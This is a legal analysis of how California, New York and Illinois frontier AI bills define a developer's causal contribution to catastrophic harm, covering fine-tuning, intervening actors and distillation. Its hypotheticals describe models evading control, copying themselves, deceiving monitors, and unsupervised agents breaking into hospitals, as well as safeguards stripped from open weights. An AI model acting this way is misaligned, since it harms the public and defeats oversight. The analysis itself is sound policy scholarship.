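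The legislature almost certainly intended the supporters' reading, and a court would have had good reasons to adopt it. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. Someone who removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, with no new data, would therefore have produced a derivative regardless of cost, while someone who got the same result by fine-tuning would not. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that distinction. A copy combined with other software was also a derivative regardless of cost, which might have covered many cheap fine-tunes once someone built them into an agent.

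Even on the literal reading, the first developer could still have been responsible. A harm also counted if the covered model itself had materially enabled it, and the original model supplies nearly all of a cheaply altered copy's abilities. The duty to test for the effects of later modification also applied regardless of what the modification cost. The literal reading would have mattered more for duties that explicitly mentioned derivatives, such as putting safeguards in place to stop them causing critical harms and making their actions traceable.

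### Harms that the developer did not cause

One of the August exclusions removed harms from the definition unless the developer had caused or materially enabled them by creating, storing, using or releasing a covered model or a derivative of one. This was the only part of the definition that concerned what the developer did rather than what the model did. "Storing" presumably covered cases where thieves copy the weights from a badly protected server. The exclusion added little for an unmodified model, because the company that created it has contributed to whatever it makes possible. But if someone else has changed the model, the danger may come entirely from the changes.

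Calvin's point about attackers who didn't need the model came from an example of this exclusion. In the example, a bad actor turns a safe covered model into a highly dangerous one, but could "just as easily" have made a dangerous model from scratch.

For most people, downloading a model that cost over $100 million to train is easier than building a model from scratch, so the illustration only works for narrow tasks. For example, a group that wants software to design one kind of toxin might have its own laboratory data and be able to train a small, specialised model for $50,000. It might instead fine-tune a covered model for about the same money, because one of its members already has a copy. If the result is no better than the small model would have been, the danger comes from the group's data, and the exclusion should apply.

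The comparison is less helpful when another company's model was an equally good starting point. Suppose the attackers need a model with broad programming skills, which they could never build themselves. They download one company's weights and remove the safeguards, but a rival has published a model that would have served them just as well. The first company's release saved them more than $100 million compared with starting from scratch, but nothing compared with downloading the rival's model. If the second comparison is the right one, each company could use the other's release as an excuse, which is the same problem the but-for test has with rival models.

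Calvin's further condition, that access to the model "didn't help", favours the first comparison, but it comes from Calvin's commentary, not the bill. The exclusion for publicly available information expressly ruled out other covered models as alternative sources, but the exclusion for harms the developer did not cause had no such wording. A company's lawyers could have argued that the legislature omitted that wording on purpose. They could also have cited Wiener's open letter, which described the bill as focused on "marginal risk", meaning risk well beyond what existing tools already create.

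Timing makes this argument harder to accept. Suppose the first company publishes its weights in January, when nothing comparable is available, the rival follows in June, and the attack comes in December. The first release greatly expanded what attackers could do in January, but it makes no difference by December because the rival's weights are also public and nobody can recall them. If a court considered only the alternatives available in December, the first company would escape responsibility because a competitor had later done the same thing. A comparison with a model built from scratch avoids this result and is probably closer to what the sponsors intended.

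### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court considered these questions. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He did not mention fine-tuning, open weights or causation.

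This objection has some force for modified models, because the bill covered them only if they descended from a large enough original. Two fine-tuned models could be equally dangerous, but if the first came from a model that cost $120 million to train and the second from one that cost $80 million, only the first could be covered. Falling prices would have made this worse. Mowshowitz had warned in June that 10^26 operations might cost less than $100 million before the end of the year, after which ever larger models would fall outside the definition.

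Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions, or handled sensitive data. Andrew Ng, a critic of the bill, had similarly argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that it was a mistake to regulate AI technology instead of its applications. Howard, another critic, had also wanted rules on use.

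Such rules suit a hospital or a bank, which can follow them. They are less useful against someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards to attack a hospital. The law can punish that person afterwards, but the developer's decision to publish the weights is one of the last points at which anyone could have prevented the attack. Newsom did not propose a replacement for the compute threshold. He did agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work with the legislature on a law based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

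## New York in 2025: the rule on human actors who intervene

SB 1047 mostly left judges to decide when a criminal's own act relieves the developer of responsibility. New York's legislature wrote a rule for this into the first RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The rule addresses the problem more explicitly than anything in the other three texts. The 2026 replacement dropped it, so courts will probably never interpret it.

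### What counted as a critical harm

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, which also had to come about in one of two ways:

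- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- an AI model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it (soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted)

New York dropped SB 1047's catch-all and its separate category for cyberattacks. If hackers attack a stock exchange themselves, asking a model for advice at each stage, neither route covers the damage, even if it comes to $3 billion. The second route might cover it if they gave an agent the goal and left it to work unsupervised.

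The second route referred to "an artificial intelligence model" rather than the developer's frontier model. The model that caused the harm could therefore be a small one belonging to someone else, as long as the developer's use, storage or release of its own frontier model had materially enabled the harm.

A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for training such models. It had to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, withhold any model that would create such a risk, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the maximums in the version that replaced it. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) points out that the fines did not grow with the damage, so a company involved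 in a real catastrophe would have had more serious concerns than the fine.

### Three conditions for harm by a human

Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities. The harm also had to be something that better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

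Suppose a company's testers find that its new model will guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon if the user claims to be writing a thesis on pest control. Rival companies already use a filter that catches most such conversations, but this company releases its model to the public without one. A group with no training in chemistry makes the same claim, follows the model's guidance for three weeks and kills 150 people. This case meets all three conditions, but changing a few facts would make it fail any one of them.

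The substantial factor test is met because the group could not have made the weapon without a great deal of help, which the model supplied. It would not be met if one member were a chemist who had already made the weapon and only asked the model to convert pounds to kilograms, because the model's part would be trivial. The words "materially enabled" would probably have excluded that situation anyway.

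The harm was a probable consequence of the release because the testers had seen the trick work, and among millions of users somebody was likely to try it. Suppose instead that the company had supplied the model only to twelve laboratories that inspect chemical weapons, and an inspector with a clean thirty-year record had used it to make such a weapon. The model would still be a substantial factor, and the harm would still be preventable, since a rule that two people must approve each session might have stopped the inspector. But hardly anyone would call the inspector's crime a probable consequence of the release.

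**Prevention or mitigation.** The filter would probably have stopped the group. Suppose instead that the company had installed the filter, hired outside experts to attack it and fixed every flaw they found. A hostile intelligence service that had been trying to break in for months then got past it with a method nobody had seen before. The attempt was foreseeable, but no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. The attorney general might still have argued that the company could have mitigated the attack, for instance by closing the accounts within an hour instead of a day.

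The second condition is the hardest to apply. In everyday English, "probable" means more likely than not. If a developer estimates a 5% chance that its release will lead to a mass killing, the killing is not probable in that sense, so it would not count as a critical harm even if it happened. The ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm would then not cover it. Since most catastrophes are unlikely beforehand, the act would rarely have applied under this reading when a human was involved.

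However, the condition concerned the person's conduct, which a court could describe more or less broadly. If a model has 200 million users and one in 50 million will try to make a weapon with it, the developer should expect about four attempts, though each will probably fail. Nearly every widely used model with dangerous abilities meets the condition if the relevant conduct is an attempt, but almost none does if it is a successful attack. A court would probably have looked for a reading between these two, perhaps by asking whether this kind of misuse was foreseeable, which is often all that "probable consequence" has meant in older tort cases.

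The third condition is hard to apply to open-weight models, because the main precaution available to their developers is to withhold the weights. The act did not say whether withholding them counted as an alternative design or a security measure. If it counted as neither, a company could have weakened the case against itself by publishing the weights and giving up its means of preventing misuse, a result the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

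The act also had no equivalent of SB 1047's rules on modified models. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* lists the lack of liability for companies that further train a frontier model as one difference between the two bills. The act therefore treated someone who removed a model's safeguards like any other human actor who intervened between the developer and the harm. Because removing safeguards costs little, a developer would have had difficulty arguing that it was unforeseeable.

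### How the rule became narrower

An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had one condition instead of the final text's three. It counted harm by an intervening human if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict the harm. This test resembles the comparison in SB 1047's April draft. The intelligence service's attack would have met it because the model made the attack much easier. Under the final text, the attack could fall outside the rule because of the company's precautions.

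The legislature narrowed the definition in two other places. The second route originally covered models acting with "limited" human intervention, which might have included an agent whose owner glanced at its work once a day. The legislature also removed "creation" from the list of developer activities, so a model that escaped from its developer during training would have counted only if a court regarded training as "use" or "storage".

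Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the act, interpreted the whole definition as a robust way of saying that a developer who triggers it has "screwed up". The third condition makes that a fair description of harm inflicted by people. It is less accurate for harm by an AI model acting alone, because in that case the definition required neither foresight nor a missed precaution by the developer.

### When another company's agent intervenes

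The three conditions applied only to *human* actors. The act defined "person" to include companies and other organisations, but the drafters did not use that word here.

Suppose a security firm asks company A's frontier model to write a program that finds weak points in hospital billing systems, and then publishes the program so hospitals can test themselves. A medical supplier tells company B's agent to get its invoices paid faster. The agent finds the program, uses it to break into several hundred hospitals' systems, and corrupts their records, causing $1.4 billion of damage. Nobody at the supplier approved or noticed this.

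If no human had inflicted the harm, the three conditions would not have applied. The attorney general would only have had to show that company A's release of its model materially enabled the damage, through an AI model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. Company A might still have argued that its release contributed too little to the damage.

Company A would have had a better defence if a criminal had deliberately launched the agent to damage the hospitals. It could then have called the criminal an intervening human actor and argued that it could neither foresee nor prevent the crime. The attorney general might have replied that the agent, not the criminal, inflicted the harm. If the criminal had meaningfully directed the agent, the second route would not have applied. Company A would therefore have had more protection if a criminal had misused the agent than if another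 company's product had been faulty.

One possible reason for treating the two differently is that the state can prosecute a criminal but not an agent. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post read the reference to human crimes as an attempt to stop people using AI to sever liability. On this view, if an agent does something that would be a crime for a person, the company that provided it should answer for it. That is a good reason to hold company B responsible, but a much weaker reason to hold company A responsible, because its model only wrote a testing program.

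The gap mattered less for the duties to add safeguards and to hold back dangerous models. Those duties concerned only *unreasonable* risks, so foresight and the cost of precautions would have been relevant. The gap mattered more for the duty to report, because a "known incidence of critical harm" was a safety incident even if no one had been careless. If company A's contribution was material, it would probably have had to report the attack.

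The final text also preserved a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. An AI agent is presumably at least a factor. But the provision set no standard for when such an argument should succeed. It began "Nothing in this subdivision", although the subdivision contained nothing else, so a court would probably have applied it to the whole article.

This provision was not in the earlier version, which instead voided contracts that passed a developer's liability on to its customers. The legislature removed that ban, so the final text was more favorable to developers who wanted to blame someone else for a harm.

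### Distilled models and combinations with other software

The act treated some models as frontier models because they were made by *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often using the larger model's answers to a great many questions. The smaller model can be almost as capable with far less computing power, so it may fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

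A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and the computing power to train it cost more than $5 million. Other models counted only if their training took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of the smaller models that companies make by distillation. It adds that OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

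Yet the act would have missed many outsiders who distilled someone else's model, because its duties applied only to large developers. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have trained a frontier model, but it would have had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, which would take 17 such models. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast, generated by OpenAI's o3-pro, that about six companies besides the biggest developers would pass the $5 million mark by 2029. Most of them might have remained outside the act.

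If attackers used the newcomer's model, the attorney general could still have pursued the company whose model the newcomer had copied. That company would have struggled to claim it had never considered distillation, because its safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

The protocol also had to cover tests of whether the model could be modified or "combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk. Other companies' models are software, so this seems to include agent pipelines. Testing every combination is impossible, since just 200 common tools would make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. A developer would have had to choose the likeliest or most dangerous combinations, and the act gave no method for choosing them.

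Unlike SB 1047, the act contained no exclusion for harm caused by a model combined with other software. A developer whose model played a minor part in a larger system would have had to rely on the word "materially" or, if a human had inflicted the harm, on the three conditions.

The public argument over the act was mostly about its cost, and none of the remarks cited here dealt with the rule on intervening humans. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared safety plans to seatbelts and airbags, and said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that the largest companies should have a plan "so their products aren't used to hurt people". Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz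 replied that none of those startups would have to do anything, which is probably right given the $100 million threshold.

### The same definition as a shield: Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which used nearly the same definition for the opposite purpose. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks.

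The bill again set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and still required that a frontier model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm in one of two similar ways. But it had no sentence on intervening humans. It also covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime requiring only ordinary negligence, while New York required at least gross negligence.

Both differences would have widened the shield. Developers would have argued for a narrow reading of "materially enabled" in New York, because a broad one gave them more harms to guard against. In Illinois, a broad reading would have excused them from more harms, so they would have had every reason to argue that their own models had played a large part in the harm.

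To win an ordinary negligence case, victims must show that the developer's carelessness helped to cause their injuries. But the more convincingly they showed that the model had made the attack possible, the more clearly the shield would have applied. They could have avoided the shield by proving recklessness or by showing that the developer had not met the conditions.

Oddly, a larger disaster could also have reduced the developer's liability. If a model carelessly released to the public had helped an attacker kill 99 people and cause less than $1 billion in damage, the families could have sued under ordinary law. If a hundredth person had died, the developer might have owed nothing. If a small model had contributed to the same attack, its developer would have had no such protection, because the bill protected only developers of frontier models.

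OpenAI testified for the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Two law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that companies would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

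In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield. Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes the written testimony of OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield, so without it they would have had almost no reason to publish either.

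The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, which has no such shield.

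## From SB 53 to the Illinois act: the wording "materially contribute"

SB 315 and the 2026 version of the RAISE Act both take their definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. In all three laws, a developer's conduct has to "materially contribute" to a disaster. California's drafters chose those words between late March and early July 2025. Before the final vote in September, they narrowed almost all of the surrounding language.

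### How the phrase entered SB 53

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. An early version, of 27 March, would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Employees could report a "critical risk", a term that HB 3506, an Illinois bill of the same year, also used. In SB 53 it meant a foreseeable and material risk that building, storing or deploying a foundation model "will result in" more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

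By 8 July, "critical risk" had become "catastrophic risk", and "result in" had become "materially contribute". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only two rounds of amendments after the March version and up to that date, on 23 May and 8 July, so one of them introduced "materially contribute".

By then, Wiener had rewritten SB 53 to follow a June report on frontier AI that Newsom had requested from a group of experts after the veto. The bill would now require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, connects the definition to the experts' advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology. The committee wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier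 model could guide the same person through making a new one.

This explains the July text's list of dangerous abilities better than it explains the verb. The committee gave no reason for dropping "result in", but a likely one is that the bill requires companies to plan for misuse, and "result in" doesn't clearly cover attacks committed by people. If a group releases a virus that a model helped it design, the model's developer can argue that the deaths resulted from the group's decision and not from the release of the model. That argument is harder to make with "contribute", because several people and things can contribute to one event.

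The committee's amendments at the July hearing lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold. The committee did not explain the lower casualty threshold, though it explained its other main amendments at length, including yearly outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold for large developers.

For a few weeks, the definition would also have affected the size of the fine. Under the July amendments, penalties were lowest for developers that broke the law unknowingly and endangered nobody, and highest for those that knowingly created a catastrophic risk or a danger of death or serious injury. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) gives maximum penalties ranging from $10,000 to $10 million. The enacted version has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on the violation's severity.

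Chamber of Progress, the industry group that also opposed the RAISE Act, called the definition vague and overreaching. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September, the group objected to the phrase "materially likely", which appears in neither the July definition nor the September one. It also criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in the March version but not in the rewritten bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, though, because SB 53 uses "material" and "materially" several times in its definitions without defining either word.

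### What the drafters cut by September

The bill returned to the same committee on 11 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists the changes made since July "to address opposition concerns". Several of them meant that fewer disasters could count.

The July definition depended on a "dangerous capability", which a model had if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the enacted text, the model has to carry out the attack itself, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal has a model write attack software, reads through it and then launches it, the model has provided the kind of assistance that the July text covered. That probably isn't enough under the enacted text, however much damage follows, because a person ran the attack. An agent that works for nine hours while its user checks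 on it twice is harder to classify, since SB 53 doesn't specify how much supervision is meaningful.

The list of crimes that a model might commit on its own also shrank. The March version included any violation of California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The 8 July version listed extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony". The enacted version lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not arson. If an unsupervised agent sets fire to a warehouse and destroys $2 billion of goods without hurting anyone, the loss doesn't count unless the agent was also evading somebody's control. Deaths through gross negligence generally don't count either, so the definition excludes many accidents.

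For weapons, SB 53 requires only that a frontier model provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. People can do all the rest. SB 53 also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, even if the model does nothing criminal. For example, an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, copies itself to other machines and overloads a telephone network would qualify if more than 50 people died because they could not call an ambulance.

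The July text of SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text kept only the single incident. If an agent attacks 40 hospitals over ten months and each attack costs $30 million, the total is $1.2 billion. Most people would call that one scheme, but a developer could call it 40 incidents, each far below the threshold. A court could still treat the connected attacks as one incident, because SB 53 doesn't define the word, but the developer would point out that the drafters deleted the two terms that best fit the case.

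The drafters also replaced "foundation model" with "frontier model" throughout the definition, which excluded smaller models. The developer's conduct must concern "a frontier model", and the incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of the listed things, but nothing requires these to be the same model. Read literally, company A's release of its model could materially contribute to an attack that company B's model carries out, though the legislature may well have had only one model in mind.

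### The developer's conduct and the model's contribution

The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Under SB 1047, the risk had to be unreasonable, which involved weighing the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of precautions. SB 53 requires no such weighing. A risk can be catastrophic under the statute even if releasing the model is sensible, because the statute imposes a duty to disclose and manage the risk, not a ban on release.

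The wording requires both a material risk and a material contribution, and one can exist without the other. A company might believe there is a 5% chance that criminals will kill hundreds of people with a nerve agent next year, and that they will use its model to translate the labels on the bottles. Almost anyone would call that risk of an attack material, but the model's contribution to it would be trivial. Another model might be able to design a plague from start to finish, but sit on a disconnected computer in a vault with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever getting out. Its contribution would be enormous, but the risk is probably not material.

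The relevant conduct is the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. The March version did not include "use". The word refers to the developer's own use, so a model that is never released can pose a catastrophic risk, for example if the developer lets it run a data centre. A customer's use is relevant because the developer deployed the model by making it available.

"Materially contribute" appears a second time, in an exclusion for harm by a frontier model "in combination with other software". There the model must have contributed, whereas the main definition refers to the developer's conduct. Summaries tend to blur this difference. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, describes a risk that a frontier model could contribute to the harm, and MultiState described the July text in much the same way.

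SB 1047 had the model and the developer's conduct the other way round. Its main definition covered harm that a covered model had caused or materially enabled, and the developer's conduct appeared in an exclusion. The reversal may not change many outcomes, because no model can contribute to anything unless somebody develops it, and "development" is on the list of conduct. If a court reads that word as broadly as possible, a developer has materially contributed to a disaster whenever its model has. The result might differ if the court also considered whether the harm would have happened without the developer's conduct, for instance because the attackers could have used an equally good model from someone else.

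A developer's conduct can also contribute to an attack in which its model plays no part. If Company A lets a customer train a new frontier model on the answers A's model gives, and the new model later carries out a cyberattack on its own, A's decision to supply those answers arguably contributed to the attack. The exclusion for combined software would not obviously help A, because nobody combined A's model with anything.

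### What does not count

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

The change from "covered model" to "foundation model" makes the exclusion narrower. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller AI model that gave the same answer. At least for information, SB 53 doesn't let a developer point to another foundation model of any size. If a frontier developer's model gives a recipe for a nerve agent, the developer can't defend itself by showing that a small open-weight model has given the same recipe for a year and that thousands of people have copies of that model.

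In another respect the exclusion is wider, because SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person. A complete set of instructions in an obscure journal may be publicly accessible even if only a specialist would find or understand it. But the exclusion applies only if the information is accessible in a "substantially similar form". In Calvin's example for SB 1047, a model pieces together instructions for a biological weapon from scattered papers. The exclusion shouldn't cover that case, because the scattered fragments are not much like a single set of instructions.

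SB 1047's exclusion for combined software expressly covered combinations with "other models". SB 53 dropped those words, but its exclusion probably still covers such combinations. The phrase "other software" implies that the frontier model is itself software, in which case another AI model must be software too. The point rarely matters, because a developer whose model contributed almost nothing is already outside the main definition. The exclusion does not protect a developer whose model contributed materially, even if the other software contributed more.

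The drafters wrote this exclusion in the past tense. It applies if the model "did not" materially contribute to the harm, although the definition is about a risk of future harm. A company assessing a model before release presumably has to read "did not" as "would not".

Two further limits are new. Risks from lawful activity of the federal government don't count, which presumably excludes lawful military use. A fall in share value doesn't count as property loss. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment and the victim's market value drops by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts toward the threshold.

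It is less clear whether lost income counts. The March version covered damage to "rights in money or property", but the enacted version covers damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible "property". If a manufacturer has to close for three weeks, the manufacturer and the developer could dispute whether the income it would have earned was its property. A cyberattack can stop a business without damaging much, so the answer could decide whether the losses that count reach $1 billion.

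### Models that someone else has changed

SB 1047 had rules for when a modified model stopped being the original developer's responsibility. SB 53 has no such rules, no category of derivative models, and no fine-tuning threshold at which responsibility passes to someone else. But its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or combination with other software.

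Letting people change a model is therefore part of deploying it. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model, and someone removes the safeguards and uses the model to make a weapon. The company can argue that the danger came from the change. But it deployed the model partly by offering it for modification, and removing safeguards is inexpensive and common enough that the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, as when outside testers try to break its safeguards before release.

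The person who changes the model will not usually become a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that only the person's own computing power counts. Someone who downloads a model trained with 3×10^26 operations and adds another 10^24 is far below the threshold of 10^26.

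However, the original training run might count toward a fine-tuner's total if the fine-tuner is the developer of the new version. The threshold includes the original run as well as any later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies to an earlier foundation model, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the total as cumulative. On this reading, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report before sharing the new version. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted this, since it wrote in its findings that it wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

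However, the natural reading leaves a gap much like the one in SB 1047's 25% rule. If company X trains an open-weight model with 7×10^25 operations and company Y adds 6×10^25, the total is 1.3×10^26, which is over the threshold even though neither company has used 10^26 itself. The model may well be a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish or report anything about it.

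### New York replaces its own test

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, S. 8828, removed "caused or materially enabled" and all three conditions for harm by an intervening human. Two of those conditions have a rough equivalent in the new definition, which requires that a developer's activities contribute materially to the harm, rather than be a "substantial factor" in it, and that the risk as a whole be foreseeable, rather than the human's conduct be foreseeable as a "probable consequence". The second change also removes the difficulty that most catastrophes are improbable.

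The third condition, that reasonable precautions could have prevented or mitigated the harm, has no equivalent in the new definition. The 2025 text might have excused a developer if a hostile intelligence service got past excellent safeguards and used the developer's model to build a weapon. Under the new definition that harm can count, because the quality of the safeguards affects how large and how foreseeable the risk is but is not a separate test. This is reasonable if the purpose is to inform the state about dangers, but would be harsh if it were to assign blame.

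The 2025 conditions had also protected a developer when a human intervened but not when another company's AI agent did. The new text has no special rule for either case. Human involvement still matters for cyberattacks, because one that a person meaningfully supervises is not a listed incident.

New York kept a clause, absent from SB 53, that lets a developer assert that others are responsible for a harm. The difference is probably small, since a company can make that argument in California, Illinois or anywhere else without such a clause. The argument is also only a partial answer to the "materially contribute" test, because several parties can meet that test at once. A model may have contributed materially to a disaster even if attackers bear nearly all the blame.

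### Illinois follows

The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by the end of May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's text opens with the same words as California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also describes the three definitions as consistent. But in its paraphrase, the developer's conduct must materially contribute to deaths or injuries, or "result in" the property loss. That would be a stricter causal test for property loss than for deaths or injuries. In SB 53 "materially contribute" governs both, and Davis Wright Tremaine summarises the Illinois wording in the same way, so "result in" is probably a loose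 paraphrase.

| Text | Causal link | Deaths or serious injuries | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | "will result in" | More than 100 | A weapon, a cyberattack, a crime by a model with limited human intervention, or a model evading control |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 | A weapon, or a crime by an AI model with no meaningful human intervention |
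| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "will materially contribute to" | More than 100 | An incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability |
| SB 53 as enacted; New York and Illinois, 2026 | "will materially contribute to" | More than 50 | A single incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things |

Every version also has an alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage.

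The states share the wording, but different officials will apply it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. In Illinois, the emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the act in consultation with the attorney general. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois act to cover almost every developer that the other two laws cover, provided the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. A single disaster could therefore lead three states to interpret "materially contribute" separately, and no state's courts would have to follow another's.

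### What the definition triggers

Most of the duties in SB 53, the only one of the three acts in force, depend on the definition. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk, but the act doesn't prescribe any. In practice, the company is therefore the first to decide what counts as a material contribution. If it leaves out a type of risk because it reads the definition narrowly, the Attorney General would have to show that the reading was wrong.

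A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The public doesn't see these internal-use summaries.

No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed what it said has not broken the rule. This gives some protection to a developer that publicly denies its model contributed to a disaster and later turns out to be mistaken, but none if its engineers had already told it that the model contributed.

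The duty to report incidents also applies to every frontier developer. Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authority, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

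Unauthorised access and loss of control require a report after a single injury, so a company may have to report long before 50 people are hurt. But harm from a catastrophic risk requires a report only if the risk meets the full statutory definition, which includes being foreseeable. If a model contributes to 80 deaths in a way that no developer could reasonably have foreseen, there was arguably no catastrophic risk, and the company might not have to report the deaths in this category. That would be unfortunate, because a state would most want to hear about the disasters nobody foresaw.

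A developer must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, much sooner than California's ordinary deadline. It can amend the report when it learns more. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty, which covers failing to publish or report, making false statements, and breaching their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them.

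SB 53's whistleblower rules repeat the act's definition of catastrophic risk but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to report incidents involving that model. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules.

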